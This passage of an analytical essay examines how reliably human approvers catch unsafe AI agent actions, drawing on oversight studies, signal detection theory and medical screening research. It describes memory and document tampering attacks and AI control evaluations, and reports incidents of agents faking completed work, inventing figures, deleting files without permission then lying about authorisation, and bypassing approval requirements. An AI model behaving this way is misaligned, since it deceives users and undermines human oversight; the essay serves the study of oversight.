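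These figures count participants who answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's work. They are not catch rates for approval prompts, because participants never had to allow or block an action. A participant might have found a ranking odd and accepted it anyway, but an approval prompt might have made the same person look more closely. In most of the scenarios, the attacker had altered a document or a piece of advice, which an approval prompt would not pause.

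Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure how often participants would distrust harmless output, the equivalent of a false-block rate. A participant who answered "unsure" every time would have scored 100%. The warnings may have helped people recognise manipulation, or may only have made them more suspicious of everything. The interrupting alert also depends on software that has already identified the suspicious output. Even with the alert, participants noticed nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks.

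### The mix of attacks in HAT-Lab

Five of the nine scenarios tamper with the information an agent reads, three with what it remembers and one with its tools. Li and colleagues chose these proportions to reflect the real threat, which they judged from how often each type of tampering appears in academic papers. But what researchers study can differ greatly from what happens to users, as Wang, Alam and colleagues found for prompt injection.

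The choice of scenarios matters most with the strongest warning, because the alert helped far more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | Noticed with baseline notice | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing transport | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. A participant can quickly look over a letter or a search result, but needs longer to compare travel options or judge whether an email is genuine.

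These results are the study's closest match to the invented example of 90%, 65% and 20%. Averaged over all nine scenarios, the alert raised the share of attacks that people noticed from 8.6% to 25%. An attacker who knew the results would concentrate on email and transport, where people noticed only 15% with the alert, so the alert would help much less against that attacker than the average suggests. The numbers are rough, since the percentages for the alert appear to come from about 20 people per task, which would make 15% three people.

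The small groups matter even more for the study's best-known claim, an "expert's paradox" in which technical professionals notice fewer attacks than other people. In the baseline condition, professionals noticed the attack in 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%), and everyone else did in 33 of 342 (9.6%). By a simple calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from professionals noticing about 2 percentage points more attacks to noticing 7 or 8 points fewer.

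The gap looks more striking in the two programming tasks. In the first, no professionals noticed the attack, compared with 8.1% of other users. In the second, 9.1% of professionals and 13.5% of other users noticed it. These percentages fit groups of about 22 professionals and 37 others. If two professionals had noticed the attack in the first task, their rate would have been higher than the other users' rate. So the results don't show that expertise makes people worse at noticing attacks, but they don't suggest that it helps much either.

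### Attacks that are easy to notice

An action that comes from an adversary can still look suspicious. *VerificAgent* (2025) describes an agent that saves lessons from earlier tasks in a memory file, which people review before the agent relies on it. In 60 trials, the researchers tried to plant harmful rules in this file. Thirteen got past two automatic filters, and the human reviewers removed all 13. Some of these rules were openly dangerous, such as an instruction not to ask before deleting old versions of files.

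The reviewers caught all 13 bad rules, but so small a sample leaves their true catch rate uncertain, because reviewers who catch only 80% of such rules would still catch all 13 about once in 18 attempts. Even so, the contrast with HAT-Lab is large. The reviewers were assigned to look for bad rules, which were written in plain language, while HAT-Lab's participants were busy with another task and often couldn't see the manipulation. Reporting only that a test contained "attacks" leaves out most of what determines the result.

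*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) uses a measure closer to an approval decision. The adversary is a web page designer who steers visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The researchers showed 22 people recordings of a web agent, OpenAI's Operator, on such pages. They counted letting the recording continue as approval and skipping ahead as disagreement. Each person also did eight tasks without the agent, so the researchers can separate what people miss when overseeing an agent from what they would have missed anyway.

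### Agents that mislead their users

In these studies the adversary is an outsider. An agent could also mislead its user without any attacker, and researchers have begun to collect reports of this. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts in which people shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. They looked for "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the user or developer, and for "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

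Their search covered October 2025 to March 2026 and returned about 3.4 million posts. One language model narrowed these to 183,420, and a second scored each of those from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 only just met this standard with a score of 5, which means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the report's credibility was in some doubt. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post that openly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code.

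The collection contains many reports of agents deceiving people. Most often, an agent pretended to have done something. One claimed to have saved files it had never written to disk, and another invented performance figures for a trading strategy it had never tested. In either case, an approver would have had no action to block, although the false report could influence what she approved next. Other incidents bear more directly on approval. One coding agent deployed a website and deleted files without permission, then falsely claimed that the user had authorised it.

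A test writer can use these incidents as examples of what agents sometimes do, but not to decide how common deception should be in a test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't know how many sessions ended without an incident, so they can't calculate a rate. They also acknowledge that a report of scheming may really describe a misunderstood instruction, that some screenshots may be fake, and that X over-represents technology professionals. Like other incident reports, the collection leaves out whatever users didn't notice, so it omits successful deceptions.

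The monthly totals are hard to interpret. They rose from 65 incidents in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers say the rise could reflect changes in the agents, wider use of them or more reporting. The same organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, now runs a continuing count called the Loss of Control Observatory. According to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), it recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. If the method stayed the same, the monthly total must have fallen by roughly half between March and June. A test based on the July reports could give deception twice the weight of one based on June's, and there would be no way to tell which weight was more accurate.

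Some of the observatory's cases would never appear in a test of approvers. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reports that these include cases of AI systems finding ways around requirements for human approval.

### Synthetic attacks and everyday risk

Tests built from invented attacks can make ordinary use look more dangerous than it is, as Anthropic warns about its own auto mode classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

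Anthropic cautions that 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". The testers designed the attacks to expose the classifier's weaknesses, and the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Likewise, HAT-Lab's 8.6% doesn't mean that users overlook nine in ten of their agents' ordinary mistakes.

A test with attacks measures how well people catch deliberate harm, which may differ from how well they catch accidents. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work on her own files may mainly want to know how often she would stop an accident. A company whose agent reads email from strangers also needs to know what happens when one of them tries to get a harmful action approved. The programmer Simon Willison treats accidental damage and planted instructions as separate safety problems, and worries more about planted instructions.

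How far attacks change the everyday figure depends on how common they are. Suppose the invented approver faces accidents in an even mix and attacks that are all subtle, and let a be the share of unsafe actions that are attacks. Then

overall catch rate = 58% × (1 − a) + 20% × a

If 1% of unsafe actions are attacks, her overall catch rate is still about 58%. If 14% are attacks, as among the real harms that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected, it is about 53%. Neither average would help the company with the email agent, because they do not show that her catch rate falls to 20% once an attacker is choosing the action.

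A safeguard can also do better on synthetic attacks than on real unsafe actions. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, an earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised, but 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The 17% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%, but that whole interval is above 5.7%.

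The two sets contain different dangers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using invented items. Anthropic's explanation for the misses is still relevant to human approvers. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to clean up some proposed code changes as consent to overwrite the project's history. An overeager action can look like what the user asked for even when it is fully visible, while a disguised theft of data breaks a clear rule once someone sees through the disguise.

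*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about the target, scale or risk of the action. There was no attacker, yet the miss rate was well above the 17% that Anthropic had reported. This was partly because auto mode let the agent edit files inside the project without sending the edits to the classifier.

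## How often unsafe actions appear, and in what kind of session

A test can use the same unsafe actions that approvers meet in real use and still give the wrong catch rate, because approvers' decisions also depend on the prompts they saw earlier. An approver who has found a threat in one of every three prompts will probably read the next one closely, while one who has just allowed fifty test runs and file edits may allow the next prompt without reading it.

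This may help explain why Anthropic's paid testers blocked dangerous commands much less often than players of scalex.dev's browser game. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. Each of Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in the middle of a coding session.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published its test in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester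 approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), compared with 89% for the auto mode classifier. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Each tester made one relevant decision, so the sampling error is easy to estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 12% to 16%, but it accounts only for chance variation in which testers took part. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used or what they were. If it used only a few, a different set might have given a very different rate.

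The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have cared less than a developer would on her own laptop. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. It is also unclear how much they knew about commands, because the article calls them professional testers while its chart caption, as Willison describes it, calls them paid developers.

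Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless prompts, so we don't know how well they could tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. If they blocked 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts in general, their d′, a measure of that ability, was about 0.8. That would mean they had some ability to recognise danger but a strong tendency to approve. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and a low human score supported the change it was announcing. An outside group could settle several of these doubts by repeating the test with a published list of commands.

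### The 97% approval rate

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. The company acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but sees the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The rate alone can't show that, because a perfectly careful approver would also allow nearly all of these routine prompts.

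If 1% of prompts are unsafe, two very different approvers can both reach 97%:

| Approver | Unsafe actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | All prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 100% | 2% | 97% |
| Blocks at random | 3% | 3% | 97% |

To tell them apart, researchers would have to know which rejected prompts were unsafe. Many rejections probably have nothing to do with safety. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they step in while an agent is working because it has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

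Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission prompts that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject. The higher rate for plans suggests that people read them. But even careful users would reject plans more often, because there is more to object to in a plan than in `npm test`, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes.

The survey contains more direct evidence of inattention. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For access to the internet and outside services, 36% said this, and for reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% did. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to approve at least one type of action this way (61%) as the rest (67%). Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so (70%)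 than those who didn't (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

The survey answers are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits. Approving a routine command at a glance may be sensible, but it is harder to justify when sensitive files are involved. Neither the survey nor the 97% figure measures how often people catch unsafe actions, because neither records what people did when an action was unsafe.

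### Repetition and fatigue

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test may be due to fatigue or to differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Researchers can rule this out by choosing the command's position at random for each person before the session starts.

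Whatever the cause, the overall 13.6% depends on how many testers met the command late. If every tester was in either the 17% group or the 5% group, about 28% of them met it late. If half had met it late, the overall figure would have been 11%.

In the browser game, players improved over the first few commands, but their miss rate rose towards the end. Its author notes that they may have rushed as the clock ran out. The game lasts only one minute, so it is weak evidence about how people perform over an afternoon of work.

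Fatigue also affects who is still answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at least once bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. A test that makes everyone answer every prompt therefore includes many people who would have switched the prompts off, and the people who still answer them at work may be more patient than the test's participants.

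If every prompt uses up some of the approver's attention, asking her about more actions can make the agent less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan compares software that sends a reviewer five actions a day with software that sends five hundred. In his model, safety is greatest when the reviewer sees only some of the agent's actions. The model used scored actions but no human reviewers, so researchers can't use it to determine the best number to send. But it does give them a reason to use as many prompts in a test as the product would, and to report catch rates at several points in the session.

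### The share of unsafe items

Approver studies differ greatly in how often unsafe items appear:

| Study | Unsafe share | What approvers were doing | Unsafe items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Coding, without knowing what the study measured | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | Playing a game about spotting threats | About two-thirds |
| Yan, approval for every action | 39% | Supervising an assistant through a simulated day | 59.6% |
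| Hossain and colleagues | 50% | Reviewing an agent's requests | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the interface |

The studies also used different items, people and instructions, so the table can't show that the share of unsafe actions caused the differences. Signal detection theory explains how it could have done so. An approver who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should be less willing to block when unsafe actions are rare, because a suspicious-looking action is then more likely to be harmless.

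Let p be the share of items that are unsafe. Using the earlier definitions of d′ and c, the criterion with the lowest average cost is

c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false block ÷ cost of a miss)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The catch rate then follows from

z(catch rate) = d′ ÷ 2 − c

Suppose an approver has a d′ of 1.5, considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, and uses the best c. She catches about 62% of unsafe items when 34% of items are unsafe, but about 1% when 1% of items are unsafe. In the first case, (1 − p) ÷ p is 1.94 and its logarithm is 0.66, so the best c is 0.66 ÷ 1.5 = 0.44 and z(catch rate) is 0.75 − 0.44 = 0.31. In the second, (1 − p) ÷ p is 99, so the best c is 3.06 and z(catch rate) is 0.75 − 3.06 = −2.31.

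| Unsafe share | Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Best c | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 34% | 1 | 0.44 | 62% | 12% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.06 | 1% | Below 0.01% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.46 | 62% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.00 | 11% | 0.3% |

The approver's ability to recognise danger is the same in every row. If approving an unsafe item is as bad as rejecting a safe one, and 1% of items are unsafe, she does best by approving almost everything, since approval is correct for 99% of items.

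A miss can mean a lost database, while a false block means a short delay, so treating them as equally bad is unrealistic. If she considers a miss 50 times as bad, her optimal catch rate returns to about 62%. Out of 1,000 actions, ten of them unsafe, she would then block about six unsafe ones and about 113 harmless ones. If only one action in 1,000 is unsafe, her optimal catch rate with the same weighting is about 11%, and she would have to consider a miss about 500 times as bad as a false block for it to return to 62%.

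A low catch rate at work can therefore occur because approvers are responding sensibly to rare danger, don't care enough about misses, or aren't reading the prompts. These causes need different remedies, and the catch rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

### Rare targets in visual search

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, later studies found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

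Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working clinic whether radiologists miss cancer more often when it is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

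| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.28 |

All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic. The d′ and c columns, calculated from the published rates, indicate that radiologists flagged cases more readily in the laboratory. They may also have been better there at telling cases with cancer from those without, but with 50 cases of each kind, the difference in d′ could be chance.

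The radiologists' criterion moved much less than it should have under the formula. The clinic results fit the formula if radiologists treat a missed cancer as about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. With the same weighting, they should have flagged more than 90% of the healthy cases in the laboratory, but they flagged 27%. The formula gives the likely direction of a change in approvers' catch rate but can greatly overestimate its size.

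Raising the stakes may not fully correct the problem either. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned larger rewards, but that prevalence mattered more than reward when the two conflicted. Real approvers who know that a miss is 50 times as bad may therefore still miss more unsafe actions than the formula predicts.

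Habit may also play a part. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who keep answering "no target" can start answering too quickly, before they have noticed a target. An approver who has pressed the same key for fifty prompts could make the same mistake.

The rarity of each kind of unsafe action also matters. In an airport screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 forbidden items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 27% of those rare items when they appeared, compared with 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time. If approvers behave similarly, someone who often blocks file deletions might still miss a rare kind of data theft.

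Wolfe's group also tried seven ways to reduce the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked, which was to insert bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. These bursts also increased false alarms. The browser game resembles one of these bursts, with frequent threats and an immediate penalty for mistakes, so its players may have been unusually ready to block.

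Whether the effect appears may even depend on feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people looked for a letter T among Ls, with targets in either 80% or 20% of displays. When targets were rarer, the 106 people who received feedback after each answer missed more of them, while the 98 who received none showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms. Cox suggests that without feedback, people may suspect they are overlooking targets and become more willing to report one.

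Approvers usually see the work continue after they allow a harmless command, but they may see the same thing after they allow a theft of passwords. It is therefore uncertain how well the findings from visual search apply to them, especially as reading a command differs from searching an image. None of the four approver studies in the table above tested this directly by changing only the share of unsafe actions and keeping the items and instructions the same.

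### The laboratory effect

To change the prevalence of cancer, Evans and colleagues also had to move the radiologists from the clinic to the laboratory. They argue that this move is unlikely to explain the results, because radiologists should be more motivated when they believe a patient's health is at stake. Still, the setting can affect performance. Gur and colleagues reported in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) that nine radiologists performed significantly better, and differed less from one another, in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms again in a laboratory.

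In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) found a difference in the other direction. Ten expert readers each reread 200 examinations they had originally judged at work. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the two sets of judgements was 0.72 when readers repeated the task in their own clinic, 0.73 in a laboratory and 0.69 in a laboratory without the patient's earlier images. Agreement was only 0.77 for five other readers who judged one set twice under identical laboratory conditions, which means much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency.

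The readers tended to detect more cancers in the tests than at work, but the difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found better performance in the clinic because radiologists there had help, such as ultrasound images or computer-aided detection, that the laboratory tests left out.

But their method may have made readers look better in the test than at work. They designed each set so that half of its cancers were ones the reader had missed at work. A somewhat inconsistent reader will catch some of those the second time, even if nothing about the setting has changed. Researchers who rebuild approver tests from real sessions could see the same false improvement if they choose mainly actions that users wrongly approved.

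The mammography studies add a reason to let approvers look things up in a test as they could at work. A test that prevents this may underestimate how well they perform at work, even if its artificial setting makes them more alert. The studies don't provide a single correction for converting laboratory results into real-world ones.

### When most prompts are unsafe

Yan's simulated-day study partly tests the idea that frequent unsafe actions make approvers more suspicious, because its 113 participants supervised the same actions under three approval systems.

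In the first system, 34 people judged all 18 actions. Seven of the actions were unsafe, meaning that they went beyond the assistant's task, so 39% of the prompts were for unsafe actions. In the second, a language model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven unsafe ones, to 44 people, which raised the share to 70%. In the third, 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data). They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 52% of the prompts that followed were for unsafe actions.

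| Unsafe action | Approved: every action needs approval | Approved: a model screens first | Approved: the user's rules apply first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Announce the trip publicly | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
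| Buy a lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People with the model's screening approved slightly more unsafe actions than people who judged everything. They should have approved the fewest if a higher share of unsafe actions made people more suspicious. By a simple calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points fewer to 14 points more, so there may have been no difference.

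Several features of the study could explain this. The assistant told participants whether each action had gone ahead, but not whether it had been part of the task, so they had no clear way to learn how common unsafe actions were. Ten prompts may also be too few to change participants' expectations. And if participants approved any action they would welcome, such as the airport call, the number of unwelcome actions they had already seen would make little difference.

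The high approval rates under the users' own rules are harder to interpret, because people who chose "never" didn't see prompts for those actions. That removed some of the most cautious decisions from the last column, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if everything the rules blocked counts as a refusal, 60% of unsafe actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people judged every action. Yan later added 19 people to this group without random assignment, but the result was similar among the original participants.

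Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since people with their own rules answered an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those who judged everything. The whole study took about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about what happens after hours of prompts.

Before the simulated day, participants also said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. People who set their own rules later approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received for unsafe actions matching something they had said an assistant should never do.

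## Treating a human auditor's accuracy as a constant

An approver's catch rate changes with the items she sees, the text beside them, how rare unsafe actions are and how long she has been working. Safety arguments often replace all of this with one number, h. Suppose a system sends some of an agent's unsafe actions to a person and lets the rest go ahead. If s is the share of unsafe actions it sends to her, then

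share slipping through = (1 − s) + s × (1 − h)

The first term is the share of unsafe actions that nobody checks, and the second is the share she approves by mistake. If the system sends her 90% of unsafe actions and she catches 78% of those, 10% go ahead unchecked and 19.8% go ahead with her approval, for a total of 29.8%.

The fixed-accuracy assumption is that a human auditor's accuracy, h, is the same for every item, agent and session. Evaluations of AI control protocols, which are procedures for limiting the harm an untrusted AI agent can do, commonly use a fixed value of h in place of a human auditor.

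### Why analysts use one number

Tests with people are slow and expensive. An analyst who can't hire a thousand testers for each of a dozen designs can still use the same h to compare them all in an afternoon. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) defends this kind of modelling for a system in which software marks suspicious areas on mammograms and a human reader makes the decision. The paper argues that realistic trials may be infeasible, and that a model built from the error rates of the person and the software can predict how an untested design would perform. However, it uses different error rates for different kinds of case.

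Medicine has a similar convention of treating a test's "sensitivity" as constant. Sensitivity is the share of sick people that the test detects, so it corresponds to a catch rate and not to d′. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes it as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, while acknowledging that it can vary with the population. The convention is partly justified because only sick people enter the calculation, so adding healthy people to a study doesn't by itself change the sensitivity. But sensitivity can differ between places if the sick people in one are easier to diagnose than those in another.

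An analyst may also deliberately choose h as a bound. A safety argument that succeeds with h = 0 doesn't depend on the approver, and one that fails with h = 1 would fail even with a perfect approver. For example, if a system sends the approver only 60% of unsafe actions, at least 40% get through, however accurate she is. Both checks are easy and need no data about people.

A bound between 0 and 1 needs data. To be safe, it must be no higher than the approver's catch rate for the unsafe actions that reach her, under the worst conditions the argument covers. Her average from a test doesn't meet that standard, because she catches some kinds of unsafe action less often than that.

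### When the average gives the wrong answer

The size of the error depends on which actions the system sends. Let pₖ be the share of unsafe actions that are of kind k, sₖ the share of that kind sent to the approver, and hₖ her catch rate for it. Then

share slipping through = 1 − (p₁s₁h₁ + p₂s₂h₂ + …) = 1 − [S × H + cov(s, h)]

Here S is the average share sent and H is her average catch rate, both over all unsafe actions. The last term, the covariance, is positive if the system mostly sends her the kinds of action she is good at catching, and negative if it mostly sends the kinds she is bad at catching. The fixed-accuracy assumption leaves this term out. This causes no error if she catches every kind equally often, or if the system sends her the same share of every kind.

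The error can be large, as the invented set-ups described earlier show. In them, an agent proposes 100 unsafe actions, of which 30 are blatant, 30 are middling and 40 are hidden in scripts. The approver's average catch rate is 54.5%.

| Set-up | Unsafe actions that reach her | Carried out, if h is always 54.5% | Carried out, using her rate for each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action needs approval | 100 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
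| Her allow-rule lets all scripts run | 60 | 67.3 | 53.5 |
| Software first blocks all the blatant and 20 of the middling actions | 50 | 22.8 | 35.5 |

Assuming that the auditor's accuracy is constant overstates the system's danger with the allow-rule and greatly understates it with the software filter, which blocks the actions it doesn't send her. Under that assumption, the filter appears to halve the number of unsafe actions carried out, but it actually reduces the number by 22%.

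Strigini and colleagues work through a similar example for mammograms, with invented numbers of a realistic size:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Software fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the software marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the software didn't | 18% | 90% |
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |

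The reader misses 23.5% of cancers in the trial but 18.9% in ordinary screening, only because the mix is different. Measuring a separate catch rate for cancers that the software missed doesn't solve the problem, because that rate also depends on the mix. Calculated from the table, it is 39% in the trial and 54% in ordinary screening.

Averages can also hide which improvement would help most. In the same example, making the software ten times less likely to miss easy cancers lowers the reader's miss rate in ordinary screening from 18.9% to 18.7%. Making the same improvement for difficult cancers instead lowers it to 17.1%. Difficult cancers are much rarer, but the improvement helps more because the reader depends far more on the software to detect them.

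### Commands that both people and software miss

Real decisions from Anthropic's test with paid testers can be used to check the assumption, because the company's classifier judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published the totals and reported that 800 commands were blocked only by the classifier and six only by a tester. The other numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
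|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If testers had been equally likely to miss a command whether or not the classifier caught it, the number missed by both would have been about

116 × (910 ÷ 1,053) = 100

The actual number was 110, because the testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5.2% of the rest. By a simple calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, although the 5.2% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%.

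Ten extra commands raise the share of commands that get past both the classifier and a person only slightly, from 9.5% to 10.4%. The correlation between the two sets of decisions is also weak, at 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. An analyst who looked only at these figures might conclude that the fixed-accuracy assumption was close enough.

The error is much larger for a company deciding whether to have people double-check the classifier. If it assumed a constant catch rate of 13.6%, it would expect reviewers to stop about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, more than two and a half times the six they stopped in the test.

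The most likely explanation is that some of the commands looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier. Tiredness alone can't explain the pattern, because the testers' catch rate fell over long sessions while the classifier's stayed level. But Anthropic hasn't published the commands, so nobody outside the company can check what the 116 had in common.

This calculation uses the company's own figures on one kind of item, a clearly dangerous command. It doesn't show how much people's misses overlap with the software's on other kinds, such as overwritten files or violations spread over several steps. The testers also weren't checking the classifier's work. People who know that software has already allowed an action may relax, or may look harder for what it missed. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*,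 warn that computer aids can make decisions worse and that common assessment methods may not detect this. They developed their own method using data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms.

Doctors face the same problem when they combine two tests for a disease. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if the tests tend to agree for reasons other than chance, the second detects a smaller share of the cases that the first missed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which patients took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected nine of ten cancers. If the second were equally accurate and its errors were independent, the two together would detect 99%. A low, moderate or high correlation would reduce this to 96.8%, 94.5% or 92.2%.

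In fact, the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so the two together still detected only nine of the ten cancers, or 90%. Ten cancers are far too few for a precise rate, and the 95% interval runs from 60% to 98%. But the example shows why Fanshawe and colleagues advise calculating the combined result across the whole range of possible correlations when nobody has measured how closely two tests agree.

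### Spectrum effects in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied unstable catch rates for almost half a century. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein's *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* examined why many diagnostic tests had seemed promising at first but proved worthless. It identified two main problems. Some studies included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, and some let knowledge of the diagnosis influence the reading of the test, or let the test result influence the diagnosis. Either problem could make a test look better than it was.

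Researchers now call the variation in a test's accuracy between groups of patients the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with a hypothetical pregnancy test. The test would seem very accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most people are either obviously pregnant or accompanying someone who is. It would do less well in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

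The effect arises because most diseases are a matter of degree and most measurements contain some error. A patient whose blood sugar is just above the cut-off for diabetes can easily get a reading below it, while a patient far above it almost never will. A test therefore detects a smaller share of cases in a group with many borderline patients. Similarly, an approver often misses unsafe actions that arouse about as much suspicion as she needs to reject an action.

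In two simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, 20% of people had the disease, but the test detected 85% of cases in one and 98% in the other because the first simulation had more people near the cut-off. An analyst who adjusts only for how common the disease is, or how common unsafe actions are, would miss this difference.

The effect can change a doctor's decision. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary doctor who reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. In one, researchers compared hospital patients who had the infection with orthopaedic patients, and the test detected 97% of infections and gave false alarms for 3% of uninfected people. In the other, they studied the general population, and the figures were 72% and 8%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first report, but only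 50% of the time based on the second. The doctor might reasonably prescribe antibiotics at 78% but not at 50%.

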